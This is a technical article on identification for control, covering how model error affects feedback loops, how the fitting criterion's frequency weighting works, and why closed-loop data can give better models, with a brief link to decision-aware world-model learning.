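# Identification for Control as a Precursor to Decision-Aware Model Learning

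## Models built for feedback control, and why accuracy is not the test

Engineers who practise identification for control model a system in order to design a controller for it, and they judge the model by how well that controller works. The field took shape around 1990, drawing on two older disciplines, system identification (the statistical fitting of dynamic models to recorded inputs and outputs) and robust control (the design of controllers that still work when the model is somewhat wrong). It grew out of the observation that the model with the best predictions need not give the best controller, and that a model that predicts badly can give an excellent one.

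The same problem has arisen more recently in machine learning. A world model is a learned model of an environment's dynamics, often a neural network with a latent (internal, unobserved) state. A planner or policy-training algorithm uses it in place of the environment. Decision-aware model learning trains such a model based on its effect on decisions or value estimates, not only the likelihood of its predictions.

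### Plant, feedback, sensitivity

The plant is the real system that the engineer wants to control, such as a furnace or the read head of a disc drive. The controller sets the plant's input u, and a sensor measures its output y. For a furnace, u could be the fuel flow and y the temperature. Under feedback, the controller computes u from the measured y, usually from the gap between y and a reference r, the value the operator wants y to have. In that case u = C(r − y), where C is the controller.

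If a plant is linear and does not change with time, its transfer function G0(s) describes how its output depends on its input. The Laplace transform of the output is G0(s) times that of the input, where s is a complex variable. (Models of sampled data use z instead of s.) Setting s = jω gives the frequency response, which describes how much the plant amplifies and delays a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second. For example, G0 = 1/(s + 1) is a fair description of how a room warms up and cools down. Its gain is 1 for a constant input, 0.71 for a sine wave at 1 rad/s, and 0.10 for one at 10 rad/s.

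Closing the loop changes all of this. With a disturbance v acting on the output, the algebra gives

y = [G0C / (1 + G0C)] r + [1 / (1 + G0C)] v.

The factor in front of v is the sensitivity function S. Feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance where S is 0.1 and makes the disturbance worse where S exceeds 1. The factor in front of r equals 1 − S and measures how closely the output follows the reference. When the product G0C is large, S is close to zero and the output follows the reference even if the engineer's estimate of G0 is thirty per cent off. This is the main reason for using feedback. But when G0C comes near −1 at some frequency, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error in the estimate of G0 there can make the loop unstable. In his lecture slides *Identification, Model Validation and Control*, Lennart Ljung, who wrote the standard textbook on identification, therefore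 calls feedback both "forgiving" and "demanding". He adds that models may be bad so long as they are reliable in certain frequency regions.

### Fitting a model, and the two ways it can be wrong

Most engineers who fit such models use prediction-error identification. They excite the plant, record N pairs of inputs and outputs, and choose a model structure with adjustable parameters. A very simple structure predicts the next output as ŷ(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1). The fit consists in finding the a and b that minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and the recorded output, one step ahead each time. The general method has a model G for the plant and a second model H for the noise, and its prediction error works out as

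ε = H⁻¹[(G0 − G)u + v].

In ε, the mismatch G0 − G is multiplied by the input u, so a mismatch at a frequency that the input never excites does not affect the fit. Engineers can also prefilter ε before squaring it, which changes the frequencies at which the model has to be accurate.

With more and more data the parameters settle at some best value within the chosen structure, usually written θ*. The error of a fitted model Ĝ at any frequency then splits in two:

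G0 − Ĝ = [G0 − G(θ*)] + [G(θ*) − Ĝ].

The first bracket is the bias error, which remains however long the experiment runs because the model structure cannot represent the plant. The second is the variance error, which comes from noise and the finite length of the record, and shrinks to zero as N grows. A rich enough structure removes the bias altogether, but control engineers often avoid one because standard design methods return a controller about as complicated as the model. A model with forty internal states, for example, leads to a controller with about forty states. They prefer a restricted-complexity model, one deliberately simpler than the plant, so they accept some bias and choose where it falls.

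Until the 1990s the usual next step was certainty equivalence, in which the engineer designs the controller as if the estimated model were the true plant, ignoring the model's errors.

### Five loops

In his 2005 survey *Identification for Control*, Michel Gevers of Louvain, who had worked on the subject from its beginning, clarifies the problem by distinguishing five feedback loops. They differ only in which system and controller they contain.

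| Loop | System | Controller | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | real plant G0 | Cid, the one running while data come in | measurable now |
| Identified | model Ĝ | Cid | computable |
| Designed | model Ĝ | C, the new controller derived from Ĝ | computable |
| Achieved | real plant G0 | C | measurable only once C is running |
| Optimal | real plant G0 | Copt, the best controller for G0 | never available |

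A good fit brings the identified loop close to the experimental loop. The engineer cares about the achieved loop, but can only predict it from the designed loop. If the new controller C had been running during the experiment, the identified loop would be the designed loop and the experimental loop would be the achieved loop, so a good fit would bring the designed loop close to the achieved one. But C depends on the model and the model depends on the data, so nobody can run C before collecting the data that lead to it. Gevers concludes that the experiment should at least resemble the conditions under which the new controller will operate, and most of the methods of the 1990s try to get around this circular dependence.

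Gevers states the aim as designing the identification so that, for a given performance objective, the model-based controller performs as well as possible on the true plant. In the robust version, the engineer has an uncertainty set, meaning a set of models that contains the plant with a stated probability, and wants the best worst-case performance over that set. Designing the identification includes choosing the input signal, whether a controller is running, the length of the data record, the model structure, and the fitting criterion. Gevers calls the problem impossible to solve in that generality, and researchers have usually fixed the amount of data and the model structure in advance.

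The quantities researchers minimise do not match this aim exactly. Some researchers compare the achieved loop with the optimal one, which is faithful to the aim but involves a controller that no one can compute. Others compare the achieved loop with the designed one, which is more tractable, but agreement between those two loops is only a proxy for performance. If the plant and the model are both stable, a controller with very low gain will make the two loops agree closely while having almost no effect on either.

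### An absurd model that works

Suppose the plant is G0 = 1/(s + 1) and the model is Ĝ = 1/s. The model describes the plant very poorly. Under a constant input of 1, the plant's output levels off at 1, while the model's output grows without limit and reaches 100 after a hundred seconds. The plant's gain at zero frequency is 1, and the model's is infinite.

Connecting each of them to a controller with a fixed gain K, so that u = K(r − y), gives an achieved loop of K/(s + 1 + K) and a designed loop of K/(s + K).

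| | K = 100 | K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Static gain, designed loop | 1 | 1 |
| Static gain, achieved loop | 0.990 | 0.091 |
| Time constant, designed loop | 0.0100 s | 10 s |
| Time constant, achieved loop | 0.0099 s | 0.91 s |

At K = 100, the two loops would be almost impossible to distinguish by measurement. At K = 0.1, the model predicts that the output will rise to the reference over about half a minute, but the actual output stops at nine per cent of the reference within a few seconds. Only the controller differs between the two columns, so whether 1/s is a good model depends on the controller.

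The reason lies in an identity that Gevers uses for the gap between the two loops:

achieved − designed = (G0 − Ĝ) · C · S0 · Ŝ,

where S0 and Ŝ are the sensitivity functions of the achieved and the designed loop. The modelling error G0 − Ĝ counts only after multiplication by the controller and by both sensitivities. In the example G0 − Ĝ equals −1/(s(s + 1)), which is infinite at s = 0, but Ŝ equals s/(s + K), which is zero there, and the two cancel. What remains is −K/((s + K)(s + 1 + K)). Its magnitude is greatest at zero frequency, where it equals 1/(1 + K): about 0.01 for the high gain and 0.91 for the low one. So an infinite error in the model becomes a one per cent error in the loop.

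Whether 1/s predicts badly depends on how far ahead it has to predict. With samples every hundredth of a second, the plant and the integrator give one-step predictions that differ by only about one per cent of the current output. The large error appears over ten seconds of prediction without feedback, which the high-gain loop never needs.

Gevers credits the example to a 1989 paper on model error by Robert Skelton of Purdue University. *Sensitivity, Optimal Scaling, and Minimum Roundoff Errors in Flexible Structure Models*, Skelton's progress report for NASA, opens with a tutorial on the same theme. There he concludes that large modelling errors without feedback need not lead to large errors with it, though he does not recommend high gains in general. He also gives three models, not all of the same order, for which the same controller is optimal under a quadratic cost and gives the same value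 of that cost, even though their impulse responses look nothing alike. His simpler illustration is a steel plate. A rigid-body model of the plate is adequate under small forces but useless under forces large enough to bend it. Because the controller applies the forces, the validity of the model depends on the controller. Skelton calls the phrase "model of the plant" a misnomer, since for a given plant one can only speak of a model and a controller as suited to each other.

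### Accurate models that fail

The converse case, where an accurate model fails under feedback, matters more for safety. Skelton considers a plant with a slow lag and some fast dynamics, G0 = 1/((s + 1)(1 + εs)²) with ε small. An engineer would ordinarily ignore the fast dynamics and use the model 1/(s + 1). For ε = 0.01 the two step responses never differ by more than 0.02, so the model is excellent by any ordinary standard of fit. It predicts a stable loop for every positive gain K, but the real loop becomes unstable once K exceeds about 204. A smaller ε raises this limit but does not remove it, so arbitrarily small errors in the open-loop response can lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour under feedback if the gain is high enough.

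Together, Skelton's examples show that the gain must be high enough for the low-frequency error of 1/s to have little effect on the closed loop, but low enough not to excite the neglected fast lags. If the plant in the first example had two such lags of a hundredth of a second, K = 100 would be only a factor of two below the stability limit, and the loop would oscillate noticeably.

Ljung runs a similar case through the whole identification routine. He samples a plant with one slow and one fast lag every 5 milliseconds and fits a first-order model, which matches the data well and passes the standard validation tests. He then designs a high-gain regulator for a bandwidth of 10 Hz, and the loop is unstable. Ljung argues that identification is not at fault, because the data also support an estimate of the model's uncertainty at each frequency that does not assume the low model order is correct.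 The engineer should have respected that estimate before asking for 10 Hz. This is a fair defence of the method, but in making it he concedes that the model alone was not enough.

Gevers gives a third example in *Connecting identification and robust control*, his plenary lecture at the 1991 symposium on system identification in Budapest. His plant is a stable, sampled second-order system with a static gain of 1. He fits it with a first-order model from noise-free data, so all of the error is bias. Each fit uses a single cosine as input. A first-order model has two parameters, enough to match gain and phase exactly at one frequency, so each fit is perfect at its input frequency and wrong elsewhere. He then designs a proportional controller that puts the pole of the designed loop at zero, so that this loop settles in one sample. A sampled system is stable only if its poles have magnitude below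 1.

With the model fitted at 0.1 rad/s, the controller gain is about 3.7 and the poles of the achieved loop have magnitude 0.92. The loop is stable, but it oscillates for a long time, although it was designed to settle instantly. With the model fitted at 1 rad/s, the gain is about 8.7 and the magnitude is 1.03, so the controller destabilises a plant that was stable on its own. Gevers attributes this to a poor choice of design goal, a fit in the wrong frequency range, or both. Here the fit is the main cause. With the 1 rad/s model, designing for a slower loop, with its pole at 0.5 instead of zero, raises the gain to about 10.2, and the real loop is still unstable.

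### From separate steps to a joint design problem

Before about 1960, engineers mostly designed controllers with graphical methods and rules of thumb. Rudolf Kalman's state-space theory then made design from an explicit model the norm, with great success in aerospace, where physics supplied good models. Process industries had no such models, and from 1965 control engineers began to fit them from data. Gevers recounts that for over two decades they treated identification and control design as separate tasks. They identified a model with the best available technique, then designed the controller as if the model were exact, an approach called certainty equivalence.

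Dual control and adaptive control were two early exceptions. Dual control treats estimation and control as one optimisation problem, which proved intractable even in the simplest cases. Adaptive control updates the model and the controller at every sample, which makes the loop nonlinear and its stability very hard to analyse. Both assumed that the engineer knew the structure of the plant.

In 1986 Gevers and Ljung sought the experimental conditions that minimise the average performance loss from using a controller computed from an estimated model instead of the ideal controller. This amounts to comparing the achieved loop with the optimal loop. Their analysis covered only variance error, because they too assumed that the model structure contained the plant. The best experiment depended on the unknown plant itself, so the result gave insight more than a procedure.

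Serious work on models simpler than the plant began around 1990. In the Budapest lecture, Gevers described two communities that had hardly been talking to each other. Robust control theorists assumed that bounds on the model error were given in advance, but identification theorists had no method for producing such bounds when the model was too simple. Gevers later described the lecture as more an agenda than a set of solutions. It still drew a large response, and in 2003 Håkan Hjalmarsson, a Swedish researcher in the field, estimated that about 1,500 papers on identification for control had appeared since.

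In the first half of the 1990s, those papers dealt mainly with bias and with the single nominal model used to compute the controller. They introduced schemes that alternate between fitting a model in closed loop and redesigning the controller. Process engineers adopted these schemes quickly, partly because they had never liked switching off a working controller to run an experiment. In the second half of the decade, researchers turned to variance error and to uncertainty sets suited to robust design. Because the shape of such a set depends on the experiment that produced the data, they then returned to experiment design, which they had largely neglected since the 1970s. Gevers reported in 2005 that there was still no agreed definition of a "control-oriented" uncertainty set and that the new work on experiment design was at an early stage.

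The field did not adopt crude models as a matter of principle. *From experiment design to closed-loop control* (2005), Hjalmarsson's survey, recommends modelling as well as possible before simplifying either the model or the controller, because this order gives the best statistical accuracy. It also acknowledges that a simple model can come close to the optimum if the experiment is well designed. On that view, 1/s is a good model for the high-gain loop, but the engineer would do better to get it by simplifying a careful model than by fitting it directly.

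## How the fitting criterion spreads model error over frequency

The choice of input signal, prefilter, noise model and model structure determines where the bias error of a restricted-complexity model falls over frequency, and all four appear in one integral.

### The bias integral

After a prefilter D, the prediction error from the previous section becomes

ε = (D/H)[(G0 − G)u + v].

Suppose the experiment runs in open loop, with no controller, so that the input u and the disturbance v are uncorrelated. Suppose also that the engineer fixes H and D in advance, so that only G depends on the parameters θ. As the record grows, the average of ε² converges to its expected value. By Parseval's theorem, the average power of a signal is the integral of its spectrum Φ, the power it carries at each frequency. A filter multiplies the spectrum by the square of its gain. Up to a constant factor, the limit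 is therefore

V(θ) = ∫ [ |G0 − G(θ)|² Φu + Φv ] · |D|²/|H|² dω.

There is no cross term, because u and v are uncorrelated. The Φv term does not contain θ, so it adds a constant and has no influence on where the minimum lies. The parameters settle at the value θ* that minimises

∫ |G0 − G(θ)|² · Φu|D|²/|H|² dω.

With unlimited data, the criterion fits one frequency response to another by weighted least squares, with weight Φu|D|²/|H|². In *Design variables for bias distribution in transfer function estimation*, Wahlberg and Ljung (1986) showed how an engineer's choices change this weight when the model set does not contain the plant.

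As a toy example, suppose the plant has gain 2 at a slow frequency and 0.5 at a fast one, and the model is a single constant g. The fit minimises the weighted error w₁(2 − g)² + w₂(0.5 − g)², and setting the derivative to zero gives g = (2w₁ + 0.5w₂)/(w₁ + w₂).

| Weights, slow to fast | Fitted gain g | Error at the slow frequency | Error at the fast frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
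| 1 to 9 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.85 | 0.15 | 1.35 |

All three models are the best possible fit under their own weights, and more data would not change any of them.

### What the engineer can adjust

The input spectrum Φu and the prefilter D enter the weight in the same way. Doubling the input power in some band therefore has the same effect on the bias as filtering the recorded data to double the power in that band. Ljung calls the two interchangeable in his lecture slides. An engineer who only wants to change how the bias is distributed over frequency can refilter existing data instead of running a new experiment.

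The input spectrum and the prefilter affect variance error differently. For a model of order n fitted to N open-loop samples, the variance of the estimated frequency response is roughly (n/N)·Φv/Φu. The prefilter does not appear in this expression because filtering cannot add information missing from the data. Ljung also minimises the total squared error, bias and variance together, under a given weight W with limited input power. The best input spectrum is proportional to √(WΦv) and the best |D/H|² is proportional to √(W/Φv), so their product gives the bias the required weight W. Where the disturbance spectrum is four times higher and W is the same, the engineer should use twice the input power and halve the filter's power gain. *System Identification Overview* (Ljung, 2013) gives the rule of thumb that input power should go where a good fit is essential and where disturbances dominate.

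The effect of the noise model H is easier to overlook. Because 1/H multiplies the error exactly as D does, choosing H to describe slow drift in the measurements also gives low frequencies less weight in the fit. This makes sense statistically, since the data are poor there, but it may be the wrong weighting for the controller.

The model structure determines how much the fit must compromise between frequencies. Dividing the Fourier transform of the output by that of the input gives a noisy estimate of the plant's frequency response, and Ljung describes the fit as drawing a smooth curve through this estimate. A low-order model gives a stiffer curve than a high-order one, so it cannot follow the estimate everywhere, and the weights only determine which parts it follows.

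### The weighting hidden in an ARX model

The most common structure in practice is the ARX model (autoregressive with exogenous input), which predicts the next output as a weighted sum of recent outputs and inputs. The first-order predictor in the previous section is an example. The general form is Ay = Bu + e, where A and B are polynomials in the one-sample delay z⁻¹, the first coefficient of A is 1, and e is white noise (random and uncorrelated from sample to sample). It is often called an equation-error model because e enters the difference equation directly (Schuster, *System Identification and Robust Control*, 2020). ARX models are easy to fit because, as Everitt, Galrinho and Hjalmarsson note, ordinary least squares finds the global minimum of the prediction-error criterion.

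Dividing by A gives G = B/A and H = 1/A, so the weight in the bias integral is Φu|D|²|A|². The model structure introduces the factor |A|² even if the engineer does not want it.

This factor gives more weight to high frequencies. The roots of A are the poles of the model, and with fast sampling the poles of a slow plant lie close to 1. At zero frequency z equals 1, so A is nearly zero. At the highest frequency the samples can represent, z equals −1 and each pole contributes a factor of almost 2. For the plant 1/(s + 1) sampled every hundredth of a second, A is 1 − 0.99z⁻¹, and |A|² is about 40,000 times larger at the highest frequency than at zero. A slow output changes little between samples, so even a large error in the slow behaviour has little effect on a one-step prediction. This is why the integrator 1/s predicted so well one step ahead.

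Wahlberg and Ljung showed that least squares tends to emphasise high frequencies and that prefiltering can counteract this. They also found that the prediction horizon changes the weighting, so predicting several steps ahead acts as a kind of prefilter.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. The plant is 1/((s + 1)(0.05s + 1)), sampled every 5 milliseconds, with an input that takes a new random value at every sample, no noise, and unlimited data. A first-order model is fitted once as an ARX model and once with H fixed at 1. The second, called an output-error model, gives equal weight to all frequencies under this input.

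| | Time constant | Static gain | Gain at 1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 1 s, plus a lag of 0.05 s | 1 | 0.71 |
| Output-error fit | about 1.2 s | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| ARX fit | 21 s | 1.02 | 0.048 |

The ARX model exactly reproduces the plant's response in the first sample after an impulse. Its gain matches the plant's at around 320 rad/s, where the plant passes less than a thousandth of the input, but is fifteen times too small at 1 rad/s. Sampling faster makes the model worse, and at one sample per millisecond the fitted time constant is about 100 seconds.

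To get a closed-loop time constant of 0.04 seconds, a proportional controller designed from the ARX model needs a gain of about 490, and this gain makes the real loop unstable. The same design based on the output-error model gives a gain of about 27, and the real loop is stable.

Noise also distorts the fit when H is 1/A, because the disturbance term in V(θ) becomes |A|²Φv, which depends on the parameters and so no longer drops out of the minimization. For white measurement noise, the average of |A|² over frequency is 1 plus the sum of the squares of A's coefficients after the leading 1. The fit can therefore reduce the criterion by shrinking those coefficients, even though this makes G less accurate.

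In *Initialisation Aspects for Subspace and Output-Error Identification Methods*, Ljung met both problems in a simulated plant with resonances at 2 and 20 rad/s, sampled every 0.01 seconds. Two of the plant's four poles lie about 0.02 from the point z = 1 and the other two about 0.2 from it, so A is about 0.000016 at zero frequency and close to 16 at the highest frequency. |A|² is therefore about 10¹² times larger at high frequencies than at low ones. Ljung excited the plant with five sine waves, added measurement noise with a tenth of the signal's power, and fitted fourth-order ARX models to 50 such records. The models had the correct order but were badly wrong. They differed little from one another, which points to bias rather than variance.

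These ARX models also led to bad results from other methods. Output-error fitting needs an iterative search, which the standard software starts from an ARX model, and in Ljung's tests these searches ended at bad models. When he restricted the fit to frequencies below 50 rad/s with a low-pass prefilter, 49 of the 50 output-error models followed the plant closely up to about 40 rad/s. Keeping only every tenth sample worked equally well. The filter was needed only to find a good starting point, since a search that started from the model fitted to filtered data and then used the unfiltered data gave equally good results.

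The prefilter 1/A would cancel the hidden weight exactly, but A is one of the unknowns. The Steiglitz–McBride method, published in 1965, instead filters with the A from the previous fit and then fits again.

### The weight that the controller calls for

The weight that suits a controller follows from the gap between the achieved loop and the designed loop. The previous section stated the result without proof. Putting the two responses over a common denominator gives

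G0C/(1 + G0C) − ĜC/(1 + ĜC) = [G0C(1 + ĜC) − ĜC(1 + G0C)] / [(1 + G0C)(1 + ĜC)].

The two terms in G0ĜC² cancel, which leaves (G0 − Ĝ)C in the numerator. Since 1/(1 + G0C) is S0 and 1/(1 + ĜC) is Ŝ,

achieved − designed = (G0 − Ĝ) · C · S0 · Ŝ.

This holds exactly for model error of any size. It also applies to disturbances, because the difference between the two sensitivity functions is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

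If the reference has spectrum Φr, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the two loops is, again up to a constant factor,

∫ |G0 − Ĝ|² · |C S0 Ŝ|² Φr dω.

This has the same form as the bias integral. The two match when Φu|D|²/|H|² equals |C S0 Ŝ|²Φr, so the engineer should choose the prefilter with

|D|² = |H|² · |C S0 Ŝ|² · Φr/Φu.

With this filter, an ordinary open-loop prediction-error fit minimises the difference that the engineer cares about.

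However, nobody can compute this filter in advance, because S0 contains the unknown plant, and C and Ŝ come from the model that the filter is used to identify. Gevers attributes the iterative schemes of the 1990s to this circularity.

Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995), in *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design*, derived such a filter for closed-loop data and a quadratic control cost. They proved that, with a suitable reference signal and a correct noise model, the filtered fit minimises the difference between the two loops, measured by that cost. The proof requires a filter that changes with the parameters during the fit, which would complicate the algorithm, so they computed the filter from the previous model instead.

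Ljung meets the same obstacle with a simpler formula. He suggests the weight |Gd/G0|², where Gd is the closed-loop response that the engineer wants. This weight emphasises the frequencies where the controller has to raise the plant's gain, but it depends on the unknown plant G0. Ljung proposes learning enough about G0 from the existing data to adjust the prefilter, then filtering the same data again.

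### Why errors near crossover cost most

The weight |C S0 Ŝ|² is easier to interpret in terms of relative error. Let δ = (G0 − Ĝ)/G0 be the relative model error and L0 = G0C the loop gain. When δ is small, the gap between the loops is close to

δ · L0/(1 + L0)².

If the loop gain is 100, the factor multiplying δ is about 0.01, because strong feedback corrects for the model error. If the loop gain is 0.01, the factor is also about 0.01, because the controller hardly acts at that frequency. At the crossover frequency, where the magnitude of L0 is 1, the factor is 1/|1 + L0|². It depends on the phase margin, the angle by which L0 misses the critical value −1. The factor is 0.5 for a phase margin of 90 degrees, 1 for 60 degrees and 3.7 for 30 degrees. With a 30-degree margin, a 5 per cent model error produces a gap of 19 per cent at crossover, while the same error at a loop gain of 100 produces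 a gap of 0.05 per cent.

Gevers therefore recommends keeping the bias small around the present crossover frequency when the aim is a better controller. A higher-performance controller raises the crossover frequency, so the model also has to be accurate somewhat above the present one. The ARX fit above does not meet this requirement, because it is accurate at around 320 rad/s and the loop it was meant for crosses over at about 20 to 25 rad/s.

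A small average gap between the loops does not guarantee stability. Zang and colleagues use a standard sufficient condition for stability: the controller stabilises the model, and |(G0 − Ĝ)CŜ| stays below 1 at every frequency. This condition does not contain S0, so it weights model error differently from the performance criterion. It also limits the largest value over frequency, while least squares minimises an average. A narrow resonance that the model misses may therefore add little to the integral and still destabilise the loop. Zang and colleagues describe this as a drawback of standard least-squares identification. They also warn that when the plant lies outside the model class, a single fit cannot always satisfy both the performance and stability aims.

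### What weighting cannot do

Weighting only changes how bias is distributed over frequency, so it does not affect the limiting model when the structure can represent G0 and the noise model is fixed. The bias integral is then zero at G = G0 for any weight that covers enough frequencies. In the toy case, a model with two free gains would match the plant at both frequencies under all three sets of weights. The ARX structure lacks this guarantee because its noise model shares the polynomial A with the plant model. Ljung's fourth-order fits went wrong even though B/A could represent the plant exactly.

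A prefilter also does not make a simple model better overall. Ljung illustrates this in his slides with simulated data from a plant with several resonances. Over the whole frequency range, the first model to pass his validation tests was ninth-order. After he filtered the data to a band around the second resonance, a fourth-order model passed. He concludes that prefiltering does not reduce the mean squared error of a validated model, and only gives a good fit over a narrower range with a lower order. This can still be worthwhile for control, because a fourth-order model leads to a simpler controller.

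Giving up accuracy at some frequencies to gain it in a chosen band works only if the band is the right one and the experiment excited it. No choice of D can make up for missing excitation, and at unexcited frequencies the model's behaviour is an extrapolation that depends on the model structure and on the fit at other frequencies.

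## Why data from a running control loop can give better models

Prefiltering only redistributes the information in the recorded data, so the engineer also has to decide which experiment to run, and in particular whether to leave a controller running during it. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues recall in *Optimal Experiment Design for Open and Closed-Loop System Identification* that until the mid-1980s the "street consensus" was to avoid by all means closed-loop data, which is recorded with a controller running. This advice had a sound statistical basis.

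### How feedback biases a fit

Suppose the plant is y(t) = b·u(t−1) + v(t) with b = 1. The disturbance is v(t) = e(t) + 0.8e(t−1), where e is white noise with variance 1. A proportional controller with gain k is running, and the engineer adds a test signal r to its output, so u = r − ky. (Much of the literature on closed-loop data adds r at this point, not at the controller's input.)

The output y(t−1) contains e(t−1), and the controller feeds it back into u(t−1). But e(t−1) is also part of the next disturbance, v(t). The input and the disturbance are therefore correlated, and least squares credits the input with some of the disturbance's effect. If the engineer fits b with the noise model H fixed at 1, the estimate converges to b − 0.8k/var(u). For k = 0.5 this gives:

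| Variance of the test signal r | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the estimate of b | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.43 |

More data would not change these limits. Without a test signal, the estimate has the wrong sign. In open loop, the same fit converges to 1, although its noise model is just as wrong.

Ljung gives the general result in his slides. With unlimited closed-loop data, the direct fit approximates G0 + B instead of G0, where

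|B|² = (λ0/Φu) · (Φuv/Φu) · |H0 − H|².

Here λ0 is the variance of e, H0 is the true noise model and Φuv is the part of the input spectrum that comes from the disturbance through the controller. So the bias is small if the input is strong compared with the noise, if little of the input comes from the disturbance, or if the noise model is accurate.

### Removing the bias

*Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), by Urban Forssell and Ljung, is the standard reference on the remedies. Researchers usually sort them into direct, indirect and joint input-output methods.

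The direct method ignores the feedback and fits y to u as in open loop, but with a noise model flexible enough to be correct. In the example, the engineer would estimate the coefficient 0.8 together with b, and both estimates would converge to their true values. A lecture from Linköping University shows that a Box-Jenkins model, which gives the plant and the noise separate parameters, also produces an accurate closed-loop estimate when its orders are correct. The direct method works only if the noise model is right and the data are informative enough. With k = 0.8 and no test signal, the example's output would equal e, and no method could recover b.

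The indirect method uses the fact that r, unlike u, is uncorrelated with the disturbance. As Pelckmans (2010) sets it out in his lecture notes, the engineer first identifies the closed loop from r to y, which is an ordinary open-loop problem, and then solves for the plant using the known controller. Writing Cid for the running controller and Gc for the closed loop, Gc = G0/(1 + G0Cid), so

G0 = Gc/(1 − CidGc).

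Where feedback is strong, this inversion is sensitive to small errors in Gc and Cid. Suppose that G0 = 10 and Cid = 1 at some frequency, so that Gc = 0.909. A 1 per cent error in Gc then leads to a 12 per cent error in the plant. If the engineer takes Cid to be 1.05, the computed plant gain is 20 instead of 10. Ljung warns in his slides that the method needs exact knowledge of the controller, and an industrial controller with saturation or undocumented filters may not match its specification.

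The direct and indirect methods are closely related. The error of the indirect fit is y − Gr/(1 + GCid). Substituting r = u + Cidy turns this into (y − Gu)/(1 + GCid), which is the error of a direct fit with the noise model H = 1 + GCid. This noise model removes the bias even if it is inaccurate, because the disturbance then enters the error as v/(1 + G0Cid), which does not depend on the parameters. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, arrive at the indirect method by asking how to parametrise the noise model so that the direct method has no bias.

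Joint input-output methods do not require knowledge of the controller. They treat both u and y as outputs driven by r. The response from r to u is the sensitivity function of the running loop, Sid = 1/(1 + G0Cid), and the response from r to y is G0Sid, so their ratio is the plant. In the two-stage version, which Paul Van den Hof and Ruud Schrama developed at Delft, the engineer fits Sid, passes r through it to obtain the part of the input caused by r, and then fits y to that reconstructed input. The responses from r to u and from r to y are both stable whenever the loop is stable, even if the plant is not. Van den Hof, Schrama and colleagues (1993) build on the same idea in *Identification of normalized coprime plant factors for iterative model and controller enhancement* and estimate the plant as a ratio of two stable transfer functions.

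These methods can still produce a model that the running controller would destabilise, even though it stabilises the real plant. Such a model is a poor basis for designing a better controller, because the designer can no longer use the current loop as a stable starting point. The dual-Youla parametrisation prevents this problem. The ordinary Youla parametrisation describes all controllers that stabilise a given plant, and the dual version describes "all plants that are stabilized by a known controller" (Boeren, Lanzon and Oomen, 2020).

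To set it up, the engineer writes Cid = X/Y and chooses any nominal model N/D that Cid stabilises, with N, D, X and Y all stable. Every plant that Cid stabilises then has the form

G = (N + YQ)/(D − XQ)

for some stable Q. Let Q0 be the Q that corresponds to the true plant. Substituting this form into y = G0u + v and using r = u + Cidy gives

Dy − Nu = Q0·(Yr) + (D − XQ0)v.

The engineer can compute Dy − Nu and Yr from the records. Since r is uncorrelated with v, fitting Q is an open-loop problem, and any stable estimate of Q gives a model that the running controller stabilises. If Cid is stable, the nominal model can be zero, with N = 0, D = 1, X = Cid and Y = 1. The formula then becomes G = Q/(1 − CidQ), which is the inversion step of the indirect method. However, the method gives a more complicated model, since G inherits the dynamics of the nominal model and the controller as well as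 those of Q.

### The loop supplies the weighting

So far closed-loop data have only been made harmless. The first argument that they are better concerns bias error. When the model is too simple for the plant, the indirect fit converges to the model that minimises

∫ |G0 − G|² · |Sid|² · |Ŝid|² · Φr dω,

where Ŝid = 1/(1 + GCid) is the sensitivity function that the model predicts for the running loop. This is almost the weighting that the previous section derived for control, |C S0 Ŝ|²Φr. The two coincide if the running controller is the one the engineer intends to use and the data pass through a prefilter equal to C. The true sensitivity function, which no prefilter could supply, enters the fit through the plant's own response.

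At frequencies where the loop gain is 100, feedback reduces the power that r contributes to the input by a factor of about 10,000. At crossover, with a 30-degree phase margin, it increases that power by a factor of 3.7. The data therefore contain little information about the plant at frequencies where feedback makes model errors harmless, and much more where errors are harmful. Limit-gain experiments are an extreme case because they bring the loop to the edge of oscillation. Similarly, a world model trained on data from the current policy is most accurate in the situations that the policy produces.

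Ljung lists this weighting, which the engineer gets "for free", among the reasons for closed-loop experiments, but adds a sceptical "Well, . . .". He proposes refiltering the existing data instead, which is enough if bias is the only concern. New experiments become necessary only when variance matters too. His objection is fair if the plant can safely run in open loop and the first experiment excited it well around crossover. If the first experiment's data contain little signal near crossover, refiltering them will mostly amplify noise.

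The bias argument also depends on the running controller resembling the new one. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, describe most such earlier work as heuristic and supported by simulations. They aimed instead to prove a result about variance error.

### Why variance can favour feedback

If only errors in G matter and input power is limited, Ljung's optimal experiment for reducing variance error is an open-loop one. In his high-order approximation, the variance of the estimated plant is (n/N)·Φv/Φur for both direct and indirect methods, where Φur = |Sid|²Φr is the part of the input power that comes from the test signal. The rest of the input is the controller's response to disturbances, which uses up power without improving the estimate of G.

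However, many controllers depend on the noise model as well as the plant model. One example is the minimum variance controller, which minimizes the variance of the output. For a plant with one sample of delay and a stable inverse, it is C = (H0 − 1)/G0. In the running example, this is a proportional gain of c/b, where c = 0.8 is the noise coefficient. It cancels the predictable part of the next disturbance, so the output variance falls from 1.64 without control to 1.

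To build this controller, the engineer needs the ratio c/b, which an experiment can determine well even if it determines b poorly. The following values come from large-sample theory for 1,000 samples, with b and c both estimated by the direct method. The two closed-loop experiments use a white test signal of variance 0.1. The last column is the expected increase in output variance from using the estimated gain instead of 0.8.

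| Experiment | Input variance | Output variance | Standard error of b | Standard error of the gain | Extra output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, white input | 0.10 | 1.74 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.0074 |
| Loop with gain 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.0017 |
| Loop with gain 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.0010 |
| Open loop, same input spectrum as with gain 0.8 | 0.92 | 2.56 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.0013 |

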